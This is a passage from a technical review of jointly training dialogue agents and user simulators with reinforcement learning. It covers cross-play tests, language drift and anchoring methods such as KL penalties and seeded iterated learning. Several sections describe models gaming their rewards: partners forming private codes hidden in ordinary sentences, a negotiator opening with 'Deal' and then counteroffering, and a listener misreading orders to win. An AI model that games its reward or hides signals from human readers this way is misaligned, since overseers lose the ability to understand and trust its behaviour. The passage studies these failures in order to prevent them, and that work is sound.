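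The standard errors assume that each pairing is an independent sample. If the same goals were hard for every pair, the true errors of the differences would be smaller. But the standard errors leave out variation between training runs, and success rates varied by almost three points across the repeated runs of Cheng and colleagues. The original simulator is also a mild test, because the trained simulator started as a copy of it. Human customers could differ far more from the trained simulator.

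### Checks against recorded conversations

Because two programs might invent a language of their own, Liu and colleagues also tested the agents on recorded conversations between people. At each turn, the agent read what the human customer had written and produced its own reply. The jointly trained agent succeeded in 74.0% of conversations, compared with 71.5% for the original agent (p = 0.03). The solo-trained agent succeeded in only 70.7%, although it had done better than the jointly trained agent with the original simulator.

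BLEU, which measures how many short word sequences a reply shares with the one a person wrote, rose from 18.1 for the original agent to 19.1 for the jointly trained one. Together, these results are good evidence that the agent and simulator did not develop an entirely private code. An agent that had learned to treat "Japanese" as a request for Italian food would misread human customers and succeed less often.

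This check could still miss smaller problems. The customer's next message was recorded earlier, so it stays the same whatever the agent writes. If the agent fails to ask about the area, the recorded customer may mention it anyway because a human agent had asked. So the check can't test whether the agent can draw out missing information or recover from a misunderstanding. These are the skills an agent would fail to learn from a simulator that had become too easy.

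BLEU is an average over many replies, so a rare word with a shifted meaning would hardly affect it. These agents also write placeholders instead of details such as a restaurant's name, so a wrong detail may not lower the score at all. Both measures cover only the agent's side of the conversation, so neither directly tests whether the simulator still sounds like a customer.

### Rule-based partners

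Takanobu and colleagues tested both sides of each trained pair with partners from ConvLab, a platform for building and evaluating dialogue systems. Each agent talked to a rule-based customer, and each simulator talked to a rule-based agent, with no further training. They chose these partners because results with them had correlated closely with results from real users in a dialogue competition. The figures are success rates over 1,000 goals.

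| Training | Agent with a rule-based customer | Simulator with a rule-based agent |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 84.2% | 51.7% |
| One policy trained with a fixed partner | 84.3% | 77.2% |
| Both trained in turns | 82.5% | 75.5% |
| Both trained at once, pooled reward | 86.4% | 74.7% |
| Both trained at once, split rewards | 87.7% | 83.7% |

Training with split rewards improved the simulator by 32.0 points and the agent by only 3.5, just over two standard errors. Even before reinforcement learning, the agent succeeded 84.2% of the time with a competent customer, so its 3.5-point gain is a closer estimate of the benefit for customers than the pair's rise from 49.7% to 70.1%.

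The two columns also give a clearer test of the reward split than success within pairs did. Compared with the pooled reward, split rewards raised the simulator's success with an outside partner by 9.0 points, or five standard errors. They raised the agent's by 1.3 points, which is within the noise. Splitting the rewards seems to have helped the simulator do its own job, though some of the gain may come from the difference between using one critic and three. Some may also come from chance variation between training runs, since the agents' success with the rule-based customer fluctuated during training.

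The better simulator also had longer conversations with the rule-based agent, averaging 13.25 turns, compared with 8.64 after supervised training alone. A success rate doesn't show whether a real customer would keep talking this long or give up.

There is no figure for the supervised agent with the jointly trained simulator, so we can't calculate how much of the gain from joint training remains with other partners. The rule-based partners also exchange structured actions, so tests with them can reveal when an agent chooses the wrong action, but not when it misunderstands a customer's words.

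### Language models trained together

Results for current language models are more favourable to joint training. In *IB-RL*, Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026) trained two negotiators together to divide books, hats and balls, the task that Lewis and colleagues had used. Each negotiator earned the value of its own share, or nothing if they failed to agree. Other negotiators practised with a fixed partner for comparison. The table gives the percentage of negotiations in which models with 9 billion parameters reached agreement. GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, both larger language models, served as fixed test partners.

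| Negotiator | With its training partner | With GLM-5.2 | With DeepSeek V4 Pro | With a copy of itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with a fixed Qwen model | 89.7 | 79.4 | 59.6 | 56.3 |
| Trained with DeepSeek V4 Pro | 86.4 | 88.4 | 86.4 | 46.2 |
| Jointly trained, negotiator A | 97.4 | 94.8 | 98.4 | 71.9 |
| Jointly trained, negotiator B | 97.4 | 92.9 | 92.7 | 70.6 |

The jointly trained negotiators reached agreement with outsiders almost as often as with each other, while the negotiator that had practised with a fixed Qwen model lost 30 points when it faced DeepSeek. So joint training doesn't always produce policies that work only within the pair. But the method also mixed in older versions of each partner and penalised both models for moving too far from where they started, so the results don't show how joint training would have performed without these measures.

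A policy can also reach agreement often with new partners but get less from each deal. In completed deals, negotiator B obtained an average value for itself of 0.811 with negotiator A, 0.673 with GLM-5.2 and 0.617 with DeepSeek. It could still close deals with the new partners, but much of its bargaining advantage had depended on negotiator A.

Wang and colleagues define the mismatch as an agent's average reward with its training partner minus its average reward with partners it was not trained with. This doesn't correct for how easy the new partners are to work with. Two negotiators with 4 billion parameters each reached agreement 51.7% of the time with each other, but 58.9% to 72.3% of the time with the two large models. An agent can therefore appear to have no mismatch simply because the new partners are more capable.

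### From other simulators to people

Suh and colleagues provide the best comparison of cross-play results with human judgements. Their simulators were fixed, so the dialogue agent could exploit them, but the two could not adapt to each other. One simulator role-played users and another was fine-tuned on real users' messages, both starting from the same 14-billion-parameter base model. A second fine-tuned simulator, used only for testing, was trained on later conversations between people and other assistants.

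Language models judged each conversation, with scores scaled to a maximum of 100.

| Test partner | Untrained assistant | Assistant trained with the role-playing simulator | Assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role-playing simulator | 68.5 | 88.5 | 88.7 |
| Fine-tuned simulator | 60.9 | 72.9 | 82.5 |
| Second fine-tuned simulator | 61.1 | 73.0 | 82.8 |

Scores are comparable only within a row, because a cooperative simulator raises any assistant's score. The assistant trained with the role-playing simulator scored 20.0 points higher than the untrained one when tested with that simulator, but only 12.0 points higher with the fine-tuned simulator. It therefore kept 60% of its gain, and it kept the same share with the second fine-tuned simulator. The assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator kept 94% of its gain with the role-playing simulator and all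 of it with the second fine-tuned one. As in the flight-booking experiments, gains from training with the more realistic partner carried over better.

A developer who tested only with the role-playing simulator would have found the two trained assistants almost equal, at 88.5 and 88.7, but people preferred the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator to the one trained with the role-playing simulator 57.3% of the time (95% confidence interval 53.4% to 61.1%). The 283 participants worked on a blog post, a piece of creative writing or a personal statement. At each of at least five turns, they chose between side-by-side replies from two assistants, and the conversation continued from the chosen reply.

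The cross-play results correctly predicted which assistant people would prefer, but they overestimated the one trained on role-play. That assistant kept 60% of its gain with an unfamiliar simulator, yet people chose it over the untrained version only 50.6% of the time, with an interval from 46.5% to 54.9%. The two results need not match, because a judge's score and a preference rate are different measures and the participants worked only on writing tasks. The assistant may also have learned to score well with the judging models, and it would keep that advantage with a new simulator because the same models appear to have supplied both the training reward and the cross-play scores.

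A test on recorded conversations was also slightly too favourable. Suh and colleagues used WildBench, a set of 1,024 real conversations in which the assistant writes only the next reply, and the assistant trained on role-play beat the untrained one 55.4% of the time. Problems that build up during a conversation may not show in a single reply. Suh and colleagues also tested another assistant, trained with a more elaborate role-playing simulator. It fell further behind as conversations with the fine-tuned simulator grew longer, but the gap stayed about the same in conversations with the simulator it had trained with.

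Suh and colleagues warn that an assistant can steer conversations into situations that the simulator's training data didn't cover. A simulator that was realistic at first may then give unrealistic replies, even though it hasn't changed. Comparing it with human users before the assistant is trained would not reveal this, so the test has to use the finished assistant.

### Why a panel of simulators can't replace people

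Testing an agent with several language models is cheap, and it does reduce the risk of relying on one simulator's quirks. Phan and colleagues, for example, evaluated their agents with nine. But simulators can share the same fault. Let d_j be the agent's success rate with simulator j minus its success rate with people. This error has a part b that all the simulators share and a part e_j that is particular to simulator j:

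$$d_j = b + e_j, \qquad \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} d_j = b + \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} e_j$$

Averaging over m simulators reduces the effect of their individual errors but does not reduce b, the error they share. For example, if every simulator makes the task 14 points too easy and the individual errors have a standard deviation of 4 points, averaging nine independent simulators lowers that standard deviation to 1.3 points. The average is still 14 points too high.

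The experiment by Zhou and colleagues suggests that the shared error can be about this large. On τ-bench, their agent, built on GPT-5.2, succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% of the time with a simulator. It succeeded more often with most of the general-purpose models used as simulators than with people. The simulators were fixed and the agent had not practised with them, so these differences did not come from co-adaptation.

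The four simulators fine-tuned for playing users or for human-like behaviour all gave a lower rate than people did. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to difficulty in following the task instructions, not to greater realism. A panel that combined these simulators with the general-purpose ones could average close to 63.6% by accident, even if none of its members behaved like a customer.

A shared error matters less when a developer compares two agents, because it may raise both scores equally. But if one agent has learned to rely on the error, its score will rise more. For example, an agent that never asks questions would lose little with simulators that all volunteer their details, but much more with people who don't. Joint training could produce such an agent, so a panel of similar models becomes less reliable as the risk of co-adaptation grows.

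Testing with people doesn't remove every problem. The participants in the τ-bench study played assigned roles, and all lived in the United States. The automatic check was also unreliable. When it gave a conversation no reward, the participant still judged the task successful 70.6% of the time. Zhou and colleagues therefore recommend reporting user ratings separately from task success.

An agent's skill sometimes carries over to people. *Exploratory, Communicative, and Deployable* (2026) reports a test of a robot agent that asks its user for help identifying the right object. The agent completed 29 of 50 tasks when Google's Gemini played the user and 27 of 50 with a person, even though the person's answers averaged 4.3 words and Gemini's 30.2. This is encouraging, but the standard error of the difference is about 10 percentage points, so the true drop could be 20 points.

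Reliable human tests have to be much larger. A developer needs about 900 conversations with each agent to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between success rates of 80% and 85% at the usual 5% significance level. This helps explain why English and Heeman, Takanobu and colleagues, and Liu and colleagues all used programs as test partners. Zhou and colleagues suggest comparing agents broadly with simulators, then having people complete a smaller set of easy and hard tasks from every domain. If the agents rank differently with people, the simulator results are not a sound basis for choosing between them.

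## Holding the language to human usage during training

Cross-play tests detect drift after it has happened, while anchoring is meant to prevent it by adding a training term that pulls a policy towards human dialogue. Most experiments on anchoring use simpler tasks than booking a restaurant, such as translating sentences or describing pictures, because researchers can then compare every message with one that a person wrote.

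### Three kinds of drift

*Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language* (Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman, 2020) divides language drift into three kinds. One of these, structural drift, affects grammar and fluency. *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning* (Lu, Singhal and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of "is it a cat?" shrinking to "is cat?" because the missing words don't help the pair finish its task.

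Semantic drift changes what words mean. *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding* (Lee, Cho and Kiela, 2019) describes a translation experiment in which one trained model began writing "punk" where a person would write "child". It did this in 15 of the 35 sentences whose human translation contained "child", although nothing in its training data connected the two words. The reward can also favour a particular change of meaning. In the strategy game that Jacob and colleagues studied, the program carrying out orders began to build spearmen when told to build swordsmen. Spearmen were slightly stronger, so misreading the order helped to win games.

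Pragmatic drift occurs when a sentence is fluent and true, but the listener draws a conclusion from it that a person wouldn't. Suppose the simulator names the food when its goal is Italian or Thai, but says only "a table for two in the centre, please" when its goal is Japanese. The agent learns to book a Japanese restaurant whenever the request doesn't mention food. It would then do the same for a customer who forgot to mention food, without asking what they wanted.

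Lazaridou and colleagues measure structural drift by the probability a separate language model assigns to a message, and semantic drift by the message's probability given the picture it describes. They measure pragmatic drift by subtracting the success rate with human listeners from the success rate with the trained listener. Only this last measure requires people, so it is the most expensive to use during training.

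### Alternating reward and imitation

Lewis and colleagues kept their negotiator close to human language by returning regularly to the human negotiations it had first learned from. After every four reward updates, they made one supervised update that reduced the loss

$$L_{\text{sup}}(\theta) = -\sum_t \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t}, g)$$

Here x_t is the next word in a human conversation, x_{<t} is everything before it, and g is the speaker's goal. The loss falls when the model gives more probability to the words people used.

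The supervised updates had a stronger effect than the ratio of four reward updates to one supervised update suggests. The learning rate was 0.1 for reward updates and 0.5 for supervised ones, and both kinds of gradient had a maximum length of 1. Leaving momentum aside, four reward updates could move the parameters by at most 0.4, while one supervised update could move them by up to 0.5. Liu and colleagues also mixed in supervised updates when training their restaurant and travel agent, with one for every reward update. This may help explain why the agent's replies stayed close to human ones in their test on recorded conversations.

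The negotiator's language stayed mostly human. Its perplexity on human messages, a measure of how badly a model predicts them, rose only from 5.47 to 5.86. Its behaviour changed more. People reached a deal with it in 67.3% of negotiations, compared with 76.5% for the version that only imitated humans. It tended to keep rewording the same demand, which worked better against its frozen practice partner than against people, who often preferred no deal to giving in.

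A version that also planned ahead by simulating the rest of the conversation sometimes opened with "I agree" or "Deal" and then made a counteroffer, which frustrated its partners. The sentences were good English, but the opening words no longer signaled agreement. Lewis and colleagues suggest that the model used these openings to get its offer accepted, because in the human data they usually came just before the end of a negotiation.

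### Penalties for unlikely messages

A developer can also build the anchor into the reward. The usual form is a penalty on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL, which measures how far the policy π has moved from a reference model Q:

$$J_\beta = \mathbb{E}_{m \sim \pi}[R(m)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, Q), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, Q) = \sum_m \pi(m)\log\frac{\pi(m)}{Q(m)}$$

Here m is a message, R(m) is its reward, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Q is usually the policy as it was before reinforcement learning. If the partner stays fixed, the policy that maximises this objective is

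$$\pi^*(m) = \frac{Q(m)\,e^{R(m)/\beta}}{\sum_{m'} Q(m')\,e^{R(m')/\beta}}$$

When two messages earn the same reward, their relative probabilities stay as they were in Q. The penalty therefore favors ordinary English over an equally successful private code, which a reward for task success alone does not do.

A code that earns more reward than English is harder to prevent. Suppose that before training the simulator uses a private code in one conversation in a thousand, that the agent already understands it, and that the code saves two turns, each of which carries a penalty of 1. With β at 1, training would lead the simulator to use the code in about seven conversations in a thousand. With β at 0.1, it would use the code almost every time. The code and English would be equally common with β at about 0.29.

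The KL can also run in the other direction, from the human data to the policy. Lu and colleagues show how this connects the penalty with supervised updates:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, Q) = -H(\pi) - \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\log Q], \qquad \mathrm{KL}(Q \,\|\, \pi) = -H(Q) - \mathbb{E}_{Q}[\log \pi]$$

H is entropy, a measure of how varied the messages are. Minimising the first KL favours messages that are likely under Q, but also variety. In the second, H(Q) doesn't depend on the policy, so if Q is the human data, minimising this KL amounts to supervised training on that data. When Lu and colleagues tried the first KL in a translation task, it did worse than no anchor, both at the task and at keeping the English intact. They mainly blame the entropy term. Without that term, the results were better than with no anchor, though the English still drifted.

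The choice of Q determines which kinds of drift the penalty can prevent. A general language model assigns about the same probability to "I'd like Japanese food" and "I'd like Italian food", so using it as Q doesn't stop the simulator from swapping the two words. The pretrained simulator is a better reference because it is conditioned on the user goal and assigns a low probability to asking for Italian when the goal is Japanese. The agent needs its own reference too, or it can still change how it interprets the request.

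### Tying words to pictures

Lee and colleagues designed a task to measure drift directly. One model translated French captions into English, and a second translated that English into German. The first model's reward depended on the probability the second assigned to the correct German sentence, so the English in between was free to change. Both models had already learned translation from transcripts of talks before they trained together on captions for about 30,000 pictures.

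The full reward for the first model has three parts:

$$R = \log p_B(\text{German} \mid m) + \beta_{LM}\log p_{LM}(m) + \beta_G \log p_G(\text{picture} \mid m)$$

Here m is the English message and p_B is the second translator's probability. The language model p_LM rewards likely English, and p_G, a separate model that matches pictures with captions, rewards English that fits the picture. The table gives BLEU scores, which are higher when the output is closer to a human translation.

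| Training | English | German |
|---|---|---|
| Before joint training | 27.18 | 16.30 |
| Only the second translator trained | 27.18 | 22.37 |
| Both trained, no anchor | 12.38 | 24.51 |
| Both trained, picture term | 14.20 | 26.23 |
| Both trained, language-model term | 23.60 | 27.67 |
| Both trained, both terms | 24.75 | 28.08 |

Without an anchor to human usage, the German score rose by 8 points while the English score fell by more than half. One English message ended with the word "table" repeated six times. Lee and colleagues had also capped each English message at the length of the French sentence, because the messages otherwise grew very long.

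The language-model term repaired most of the damage, but it also led the translator to add quotation marks, which are common in the text that language models learn from and rare in captions. The picture term raised the English score by a further 1.1 to 2.0 points with each of the four language models tested. These gains are about as large as the variation between runs, but their consistency makes chance a less likely explanation.

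A restaurant booking has no picture, but a frozen model that predicts the user goal from the simulator's sentence could take the picture's place. If this model were trained on human requests, it would approximate the human listener h in the signalling game. The simulator would then receive less reward for saying "somewhere relaxed" when its goal was Japanese food, even if the dialogue agent inferred that goal correctly.

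### Mixing self-play with supervision

Lowe, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *On the interaction between supervision and self-play in emergent communication*, use the name supervised self-play for any method that combines joint practice with updates on human examples. A common version adds the two losses together:

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \alpha L_{\text{sup}}$$

L_task falls as the pair becomes more successful, and α sets the weight of the human examples.

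It matters whether agents learn from human examples before or after they practice together. In one experiment, a speaker and a listener had ten words for ten objects, and the human examples covered only some of the words. When the pair learned from the examples first, practice then gave the remaining words distinct meanings, and the pair could solve the task. When they invented a code first, the examples later corrected only the words they covered, and some of the corrections clashed with the rest of the code, leaving two words for the same object. Even learning from the examples first doesn't ensure that the remaining words get their human meanings.

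Training on human examples first and then only through practice wasn't enough either. In a game with real photographs and English captions, this did much worse than returning to the examples throughout training. The listener usually got worse at understanding human captions after each round of practice and recovered in the next supervised round. Freezing the speaker during practice helped a little, but the differences between schedules were otherwise small.

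### Seeded iterated learning

Supervised self-play depends on the original human data, which may be scarce or come from a different task. Lu and colleagues therefore developed seeded iterated learning, in which a model learns from its own successor. Each round has four steps:

1. Copy the current speaker and listener, the "students", to make a pair of "teachers".
2. Train the teachers together on the task for a limited number of steps.
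3. Have the teacher speaker write messages for many tasks, and train the student speaker to imitate them for a short time.
4. Freeze the student speaker and train the student listener to understand it.

The next round starts from these students. The idea comes from research on how human languages survive being passed from one generation to the next. Brief imitation passes on regular patterns more easily than rare quirks, so the student should pick up the teacher's skill at the task without some of its odd habits. In most rounds, a separate language model assigned a higher probability to the student's English than to the teacher's.

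Lu and colleagues tested the method on the same French–English–German task, but trained the first translator by passing the German errors back through the second. The last column gives the percentage of English messages from which a separate model could pick the right picture out of 20.

| Training | English | German | Right picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before joint training | 29.39 | 15.68 | 21.9% |
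| Only the second translator trained | 29.39 | 22.02 | 21.9% |
| No anchor | 14.50 | 27.11 | 9.7% |
| Supervised self-play, α = 0.1 | 19.16 | 27.43 | 13.6% |
| Supervised self-play, α = 1 | 29.73 | 27.35 | 23.7% |
| Supervised self-play, α = 5 | 30.84 | 24.64 | 23.5% |
| Seeded iterated learning | 29.40 | 28.29 | 21.7% |

Seeded iterated learning produced the best German and kept the English as good as before, but it didn't help much with unusual words. For a picture of a man in a harness climbing a rock wall, it produced "a man that the datawall of the datad". Twenty-two people compared the English translations with the French originals in view. They preferred its English to the pretrained model's in 60% of comparisons, but there were too few comparisons to rule out chance.

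The method also had to continue throughout reward training. When Lu and colleagues stopped it partway through and switched to ordinary joint training, the English quickly got worse while the task score kept rising.

The figures in the table come from the point in training when each method produced its best German, so they don't show what happened later. A follow-up paper, *Supervised Seeded Iterated Learning for Interactive Language Learning* (Lu, Singhal and colleagues, 2020), found that the English produced under supervised self-play suddenly deteriorated after about 150,000 steps. Increasing α only delayed the collapse and made the German worse. At the same point, the task loss and the supervised loss began to pull the first translator's parameters in opposite directions. The losses may have conflicted because the human examples came from talks while the task used captions. If so, a developer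 training a restaurant agent would do better to use restaurant conversations as the human examples than general text.

Their solution combines the two methods. The teacher learns from both the task and the human data, and the student only imitates the teacher:

$$L_{\text{teacher}} = L_{\text{task}} + \alpha L_{\text{sup}}, \qquad L_{\text{student}} = -\sum_{(o,m)\,\in\,D_{\text{teacher}}} \log p_\theta(m \mid o)$$

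Here, o is what the speaker has to convey, m is the teacher's message, and D_teacher is the set of these pairs. This version avoided the collapse and finished with the best English of the methods compared. It also predicted human translations better than seeded iterated learning alone, though less well than supervised self-play. Simply mixing human sentences into the teacher's data was unstable.

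### Choosing a convention from a few examples

When several conventions work equally well, a few observations may be enough to pick out the one people use. This is the idea behind observationally augmented self-play, the method that Lerer and Peysakhovich proposed. Each party i maximises

$$J_i + \lambda \sum_{(s,a)\,\in\,D_i} \log \pi_i(a \mid s)$$

J_i is its expected reward in practice, D_i is a small set of situations s and the actions a that members of the existing group took in them, and λ is the weight on matching those actions.

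One test was a traffic game with ten drivers. Groups that trained without observations settled on driving either on the left or the right, and a driver from one kind of group crashed into drivers from the other. Twenty observations, two for each driver, were enough for a new driver to learn which side its group drove on, but far too few to learn to drive by imitation alone.

The observations can also lead to a better convention. In a hunting game, two players could each collect plants worth 1 point, or catch a stag together for 5 points each. Pairs trained only by reward never learned to hunt the stag, because hunting alone earned nothing. Pairs also trained on a moderate number of observations of hunters often learned to hunt it.

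This method needs more examples for language than for traffic. Drivers choose only between left and right, so almost any observation settles which side to use. In the three-word restaurant game, seeing a person ask for Japanese food leaves two of the six possible codes, and seeing a request for a second type of food leaves one. For the 91 types of food in Liu and Lane's data, it would take examples of 90 types to rule out every wrong one-to-one code. A pretrained model has already learned much of the human code, so it needs fewer examples, but words that are rare in its training data are also likely to be missing from a small set of examples.

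In theory, the extra term can create stable conventions that would not exist in the real game. Lerer and Peysakhovich suggest reducing λ to zero during training to avoid this, although a constant λ caused no problems in their games. Reducing λ is safer for traffic than for language, because once everyone drives on the right, no driver gains by switching, whereas the translators kept improving their German by damaging their English.

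### Several tasks with one listener

Jacob and colleagues found a way to reduce semantic drift without using human data after pretraining. They had one listener serve several speakers, each with a different task. The two-word game shows why this can work. Let v be the probability that the listener gives a word its human meaning. In the first task, the first word is the right one for the first goal, and in the second task it is the wrong one. Let u₁ and u₂ be the probabilities that the two speakers use the first word for the first goal and the second word for the second. The total reward is

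$$J = u_1 v + (1-u_1)(1-v) + u_2(1-v) + (1-u_2)v$$

and its derivatives are

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial u_1} = 2v-1, \qquad \frac{\partial J}{\partial u_2} = 1-2v, \qquad \frac{\partial J}{\partial v} = 2(u_1-u_2)$$

If both speakers start with the same habits, u₁ equals u₂ and the listener doesn't change at first. As long as v is above one half, the first speaker's probability rises and the second's falls, so each moves towards human usage in its own task. The growing gap between u₁ and u₂ then pushes v towards 1. When a listener starting at 0.7 is paired with one speaker starting at 0.2, they end up reversing both words. With two speakers starting at 0.2 instead, all three learn the human meanings.

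The result depends on the speakers starting out alike and on tasks that use the same words for different purposes. The strategy game was a more realistic test. The listener was the program that carried out orders, and each speaker gave orders in a version of the game where the units had different strengths. Jacob and colleagues then paired the listener with a speaker that had only imitated people. The listener won 60.7% of games after training on three versions, compared with 48.4% after training on one.

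Much of this advantage may come from extra practice, since the multitask listener had played three times as many games. When the single-task listener played as many, it won 59.2% of them. With three other unfamiliar speakers, the multitask listener led by 2.4 to 4.2 points when both listeners had the same total practice. It also built the wrong unit less often. The benefit seems real, but is smaller than in the first comparison.

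### Correct sentences that people misunderstand

Lazaridou and colleagues tested with people several ways of keeping the language close to human usage. A speaker saw two cartoon scenes and described one so that a listener could pick it out. The scenes came from a set of 10,000, each with about six human captions. The speaker first learned to write captions, then trained together with a listener. Both received a reward of 1 if the listener chose correctly and -1 otherwise.

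Some versions used a KL penalty or kept learning from human captions during the game. Another froze the caption writer and had it propose 20 captions, so the reward affected only the choice among them. One selector (the direct selector in the table) scored captions by how well they suited the pair of pictures. The other estimated which picture a listener would choose.

| Speaker | Success with trained listener | Success with people | Fluency score |
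|---|---|---|---|
| Captions only, no reward | 77% | 78% | −8.63 |
| Reward, no anchor | 82% | 62% | −442.00 |
| Reward with KL penalty | 79% | 69% | −11.75 |
| Reward and captions, weight 0.1 | 94% | 71% | −18.08 |
| Reward and captions, weight 1 | 90% | 69% | −10.68 |
| Direct selector, anchored to the caption writer | 91% | 78% | −8.95 |
| Selector that models the listener | 83% | 86% | −10.02 |

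The fluency score is the log-probability of a message under a separate language model, so values closer to zero are better. The KL penalty prevented nearly all the damage to fluency, yet people still understood the speaker less often than before any reward training. Raising the weight on human captions from 0.1 to 1 also improved fluency but not human understanding. With 400 human judgements for each speaker, the difference between 71% and 69% could easily be due to chance.

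The direct selector's output was almost as fluent as the original caption writer's. It scored 14 points higher than captions alone with its trained listener, but no higher with people. Only the selector that modelled its listener clearly improved results with people, although its fluency score was slightly worse than the direct selector's.

Lazaridou and colleagues then removed the remaining mistakes in the language by letting the direct selector choose only among captions that people had written for the target picture, so every message was fluent English and described the picture correctly. They varied how much of the speaker and listener the reward could change.

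| Parts that the reward could change | Trained listener | People |
|---|---|---|
| The speaker's selector | 88% | 92% |
| The selector and the speaker's image network | 92% | 90% |
| The selector and both parties' image networks | 96% | 88% |

The listener learned in all three cases. With the fewest parts free to change, people did better than the trained listener. When both image networks could change too, the trained listener's success rate was 8 points higher than people's. In one example, the speaker chose the caption "Mike has a hat", which was true of both pictures. People had to guess, but the trained listener picked the right one. It may have learned to associate the sentence with a yellow hat, or with something no person would consider, such as the brightness of the picture.

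A speaker can pass private information through ordinary sentences because the choice of sentence is itself a signal. If a picture has five captions, the choice among them can carry up to log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits, while telling the listener which of two pictures is the target takes only one. A simulator that could only repeat sentences from real customers could do the same. It might ask for "a table in the centre" when its goal was Japanese food and "somewhere central" when its goal was Italian, and the database check would reward both the simulator and the agent when the agent learned the difference.

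This is why holding the messages to human language doesn't ensure that the listener interprets them as a person would, and the listener must be held to human usage too. Lazaridou and colleagues trained speakers with a listener that had learned from human captions and then stayed fixed. Human success rose from 69% to 75% for the speaker with the KL penalty, and from 81% to 86% for a direct selector that had no constraint of its own tying it to human language. But it fell from 71% to 68% for the speaker that kept learning from captions with a weight of 0.1.

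### How strong the anchor should be

The two translation studies show both sides of the trade-off. In Lu and colleagues' results, increasing α from 0.1 to 5 raised the English score from 19.16 to 30.84 but lowered the German score from 27.43 to 24.64. Freezing the first translator, the extreme case, kept its English from drifting, but the German score reached only 22.02. A booking agent anchored too strongly would similarly keep copying the habits of the people in its data, including their mistakes.

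A moderate anchor can improve both task success and the language itself. In Lee and colleagues' experiments, adding the two terms raised the German score by 3.6 points and repaired most of the English. The second translator had learned from real English, so it probably translated the messages better when they still resembled it. Developers should therefore test several anchor strengths and measure both scores, rather than assume that making the language more human must reduce task success.

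Tuning the strength of the KL penalty doesn't help when the trained simulator always does something that people do only occasionally. Suppose 5% of real customers state everything they want in their first message, and the reference model has learned this rate. If the simulator starts doing so in every conversation, the KL is −ln 0.05, or about 3.0. With β at 0.1, the penalty is 0.3, much less than the reward of 2 the simulator gains by saving two turns. Every message would still be fluent and accurate, so a fluency score wouldn't reveal the change.

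A simulator might likewise evade every question about preferences by answering "whatever you think is best", which some real customers also say. If the user goal contains no preference, the agent can book anything suitable and both earn the full reward. The agent then gets little practice in explaining the options to someone who cares about the choice. To detect either habit, a developer has to compare how often the simulator and real customers show it over whole conversations.

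### What large pretrained models have changed

Modern language models start much closer to human usage than the translators of 2019 and 2020, which were small networks trained on a single collection of talks. In the two-word game, this would mean that more words start on the human side of the dividing line, so joint practice is more likely to strengthen their ordinary meanings. Modern models also make better references for a KL penalty, because they condition on the whole conversation and can give a low probability to a word that is fluent but wrong in context.

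Pretraining alone, however, isn't enough to hold the language to human usage. In 2022, Cheng and colleagues jointly trained models that were already pretrained, and the models' fluency and coherence still declined under a shared reward. The most encouraging recent evidence comes from Wang, Cai and colleagues, who used a penalty of this kind among other safeguards when jointly training negotiators. Those negotiators still worked well with unfamiliar language models.

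But their agreement rates give little information about wording, and the unfamiliar partners weren't people. Nobody seems to have directly measured drift between current models that train together, with and without a KL penalty. This would be fairly easy, since a developer could save copies of both models during training and test each copy's messages on people.

A KL penalty can also hold the simulator to the wrong behaviour. The reference model is often a general-purpose assistant prompted to play a customer, and Zhou and colleagues found that such models write longer messages than people and complain less when something goes wrong. A strong penalty would preserve these differences along with the good English.

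## Paying the simulator to behave like a person

Anchoring limits what a shared reward can do to the simulator's language, but the simulator still gains whenever the agent succeeds. A developer can remove that incentive by rewarding the two parties for different things:

$$R_A = S, \qquad R_U = F + \lambda H$$

S is task success, F measures how well the simulator followed its instructions, H measures how closely it resembles real users, and λ sets the weight of realism. Under these rewards, the simulator gains nothing from sharing a private code with the agent or making the agent's task easy. The reward needs both F and H because a simulator rewarded only for F could recite its whole goal in one sentence, while one rewarded only for H could chat like a real customer and never ask for the restaurant.

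Many designs fall somewhere between this split and a shared reward. Suppose the simulator earns (1 − w)S + wH, and that its only choice is whether to mention the city centre in its first message. It does so in a share x of conversations, while 40% of real customers do. The agent succeeds 90% of the time when it hears about the area at the start and 60% otherwise, so S = 0.6 + 0.3x. Let realism be H = 1 − (x − 0.4)², which is highest when the simulator matches the human rate. Setting the derivative to zero gives the simulator's best choice, up to a maximum of 1:

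$$x^* = 0.4 + 0.15\,\frac{1-w}{w}$$

| Weight on realism, w | How often the simulator mentions the area | Agent's success |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 100% | 90% |
| 1/3 | 70% | 81% |
| 0.5 | 55% | 77% |
| 0.8 | 44% | 73% |
| 1 | 40% | 72% |

A small weight on realism has no effect, because the simulator still gets more reward from helping the agent than from behaving realistically. As the weight grows, the agent's measured success falls by 18 points, even though the agent itself doesn't change.

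This formula compares the simulator's overall habits with those of real customers. Most realism rewards instead score one message or conversation at a time. Suppose a conversation scores 0.4 for realism if the simulator mentions the area first and 0.6 if it doesn't, matching the share of people who do each. Mentioning it then earns 0.9 − 0.5w and leaving it out earns 0.6. The simulator always mentions the area when w is below 0.6 and never does when w is above 0.6. No weight makes it reproduce the human mixture, because the most common behaviour scores highest for realism.

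### Checking the goal

F requires a record of what the simulator has done with its instructions. *Goal Alignment in LLM-Based User Simulators for Conversational AI* (2025) keeps such a record by having a language model split the user goal into parts and update the status of each part after every turn. Parts that describe the user's character or rules of conduct start as "aligned" and switch permanently to "misaligned" if the simulator violates them. Preferences start as "misaligned" and become "aligned" once the simulator expresses them. Objectives and requirements move from "incomplete" to "attempted" and then to "complete".

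A developer could turn the final statuses into a reward, for example by counting the parts with a satisfactory status. The "attempted" status would let the simulator earn credit for asking for a phone number even if the agent never supplied it. A permanent mark for misalignment would also prevent the simulator from breaking character and later regaining the lost points.

The treatment of preferences is less suitable, because a simulator penalized for every unexpressed preference would learn to mention even those that matter only in some conversations. For example, Mei Davis's preference for the larger saving matters only if the shop can't do both the return and the exchanges.

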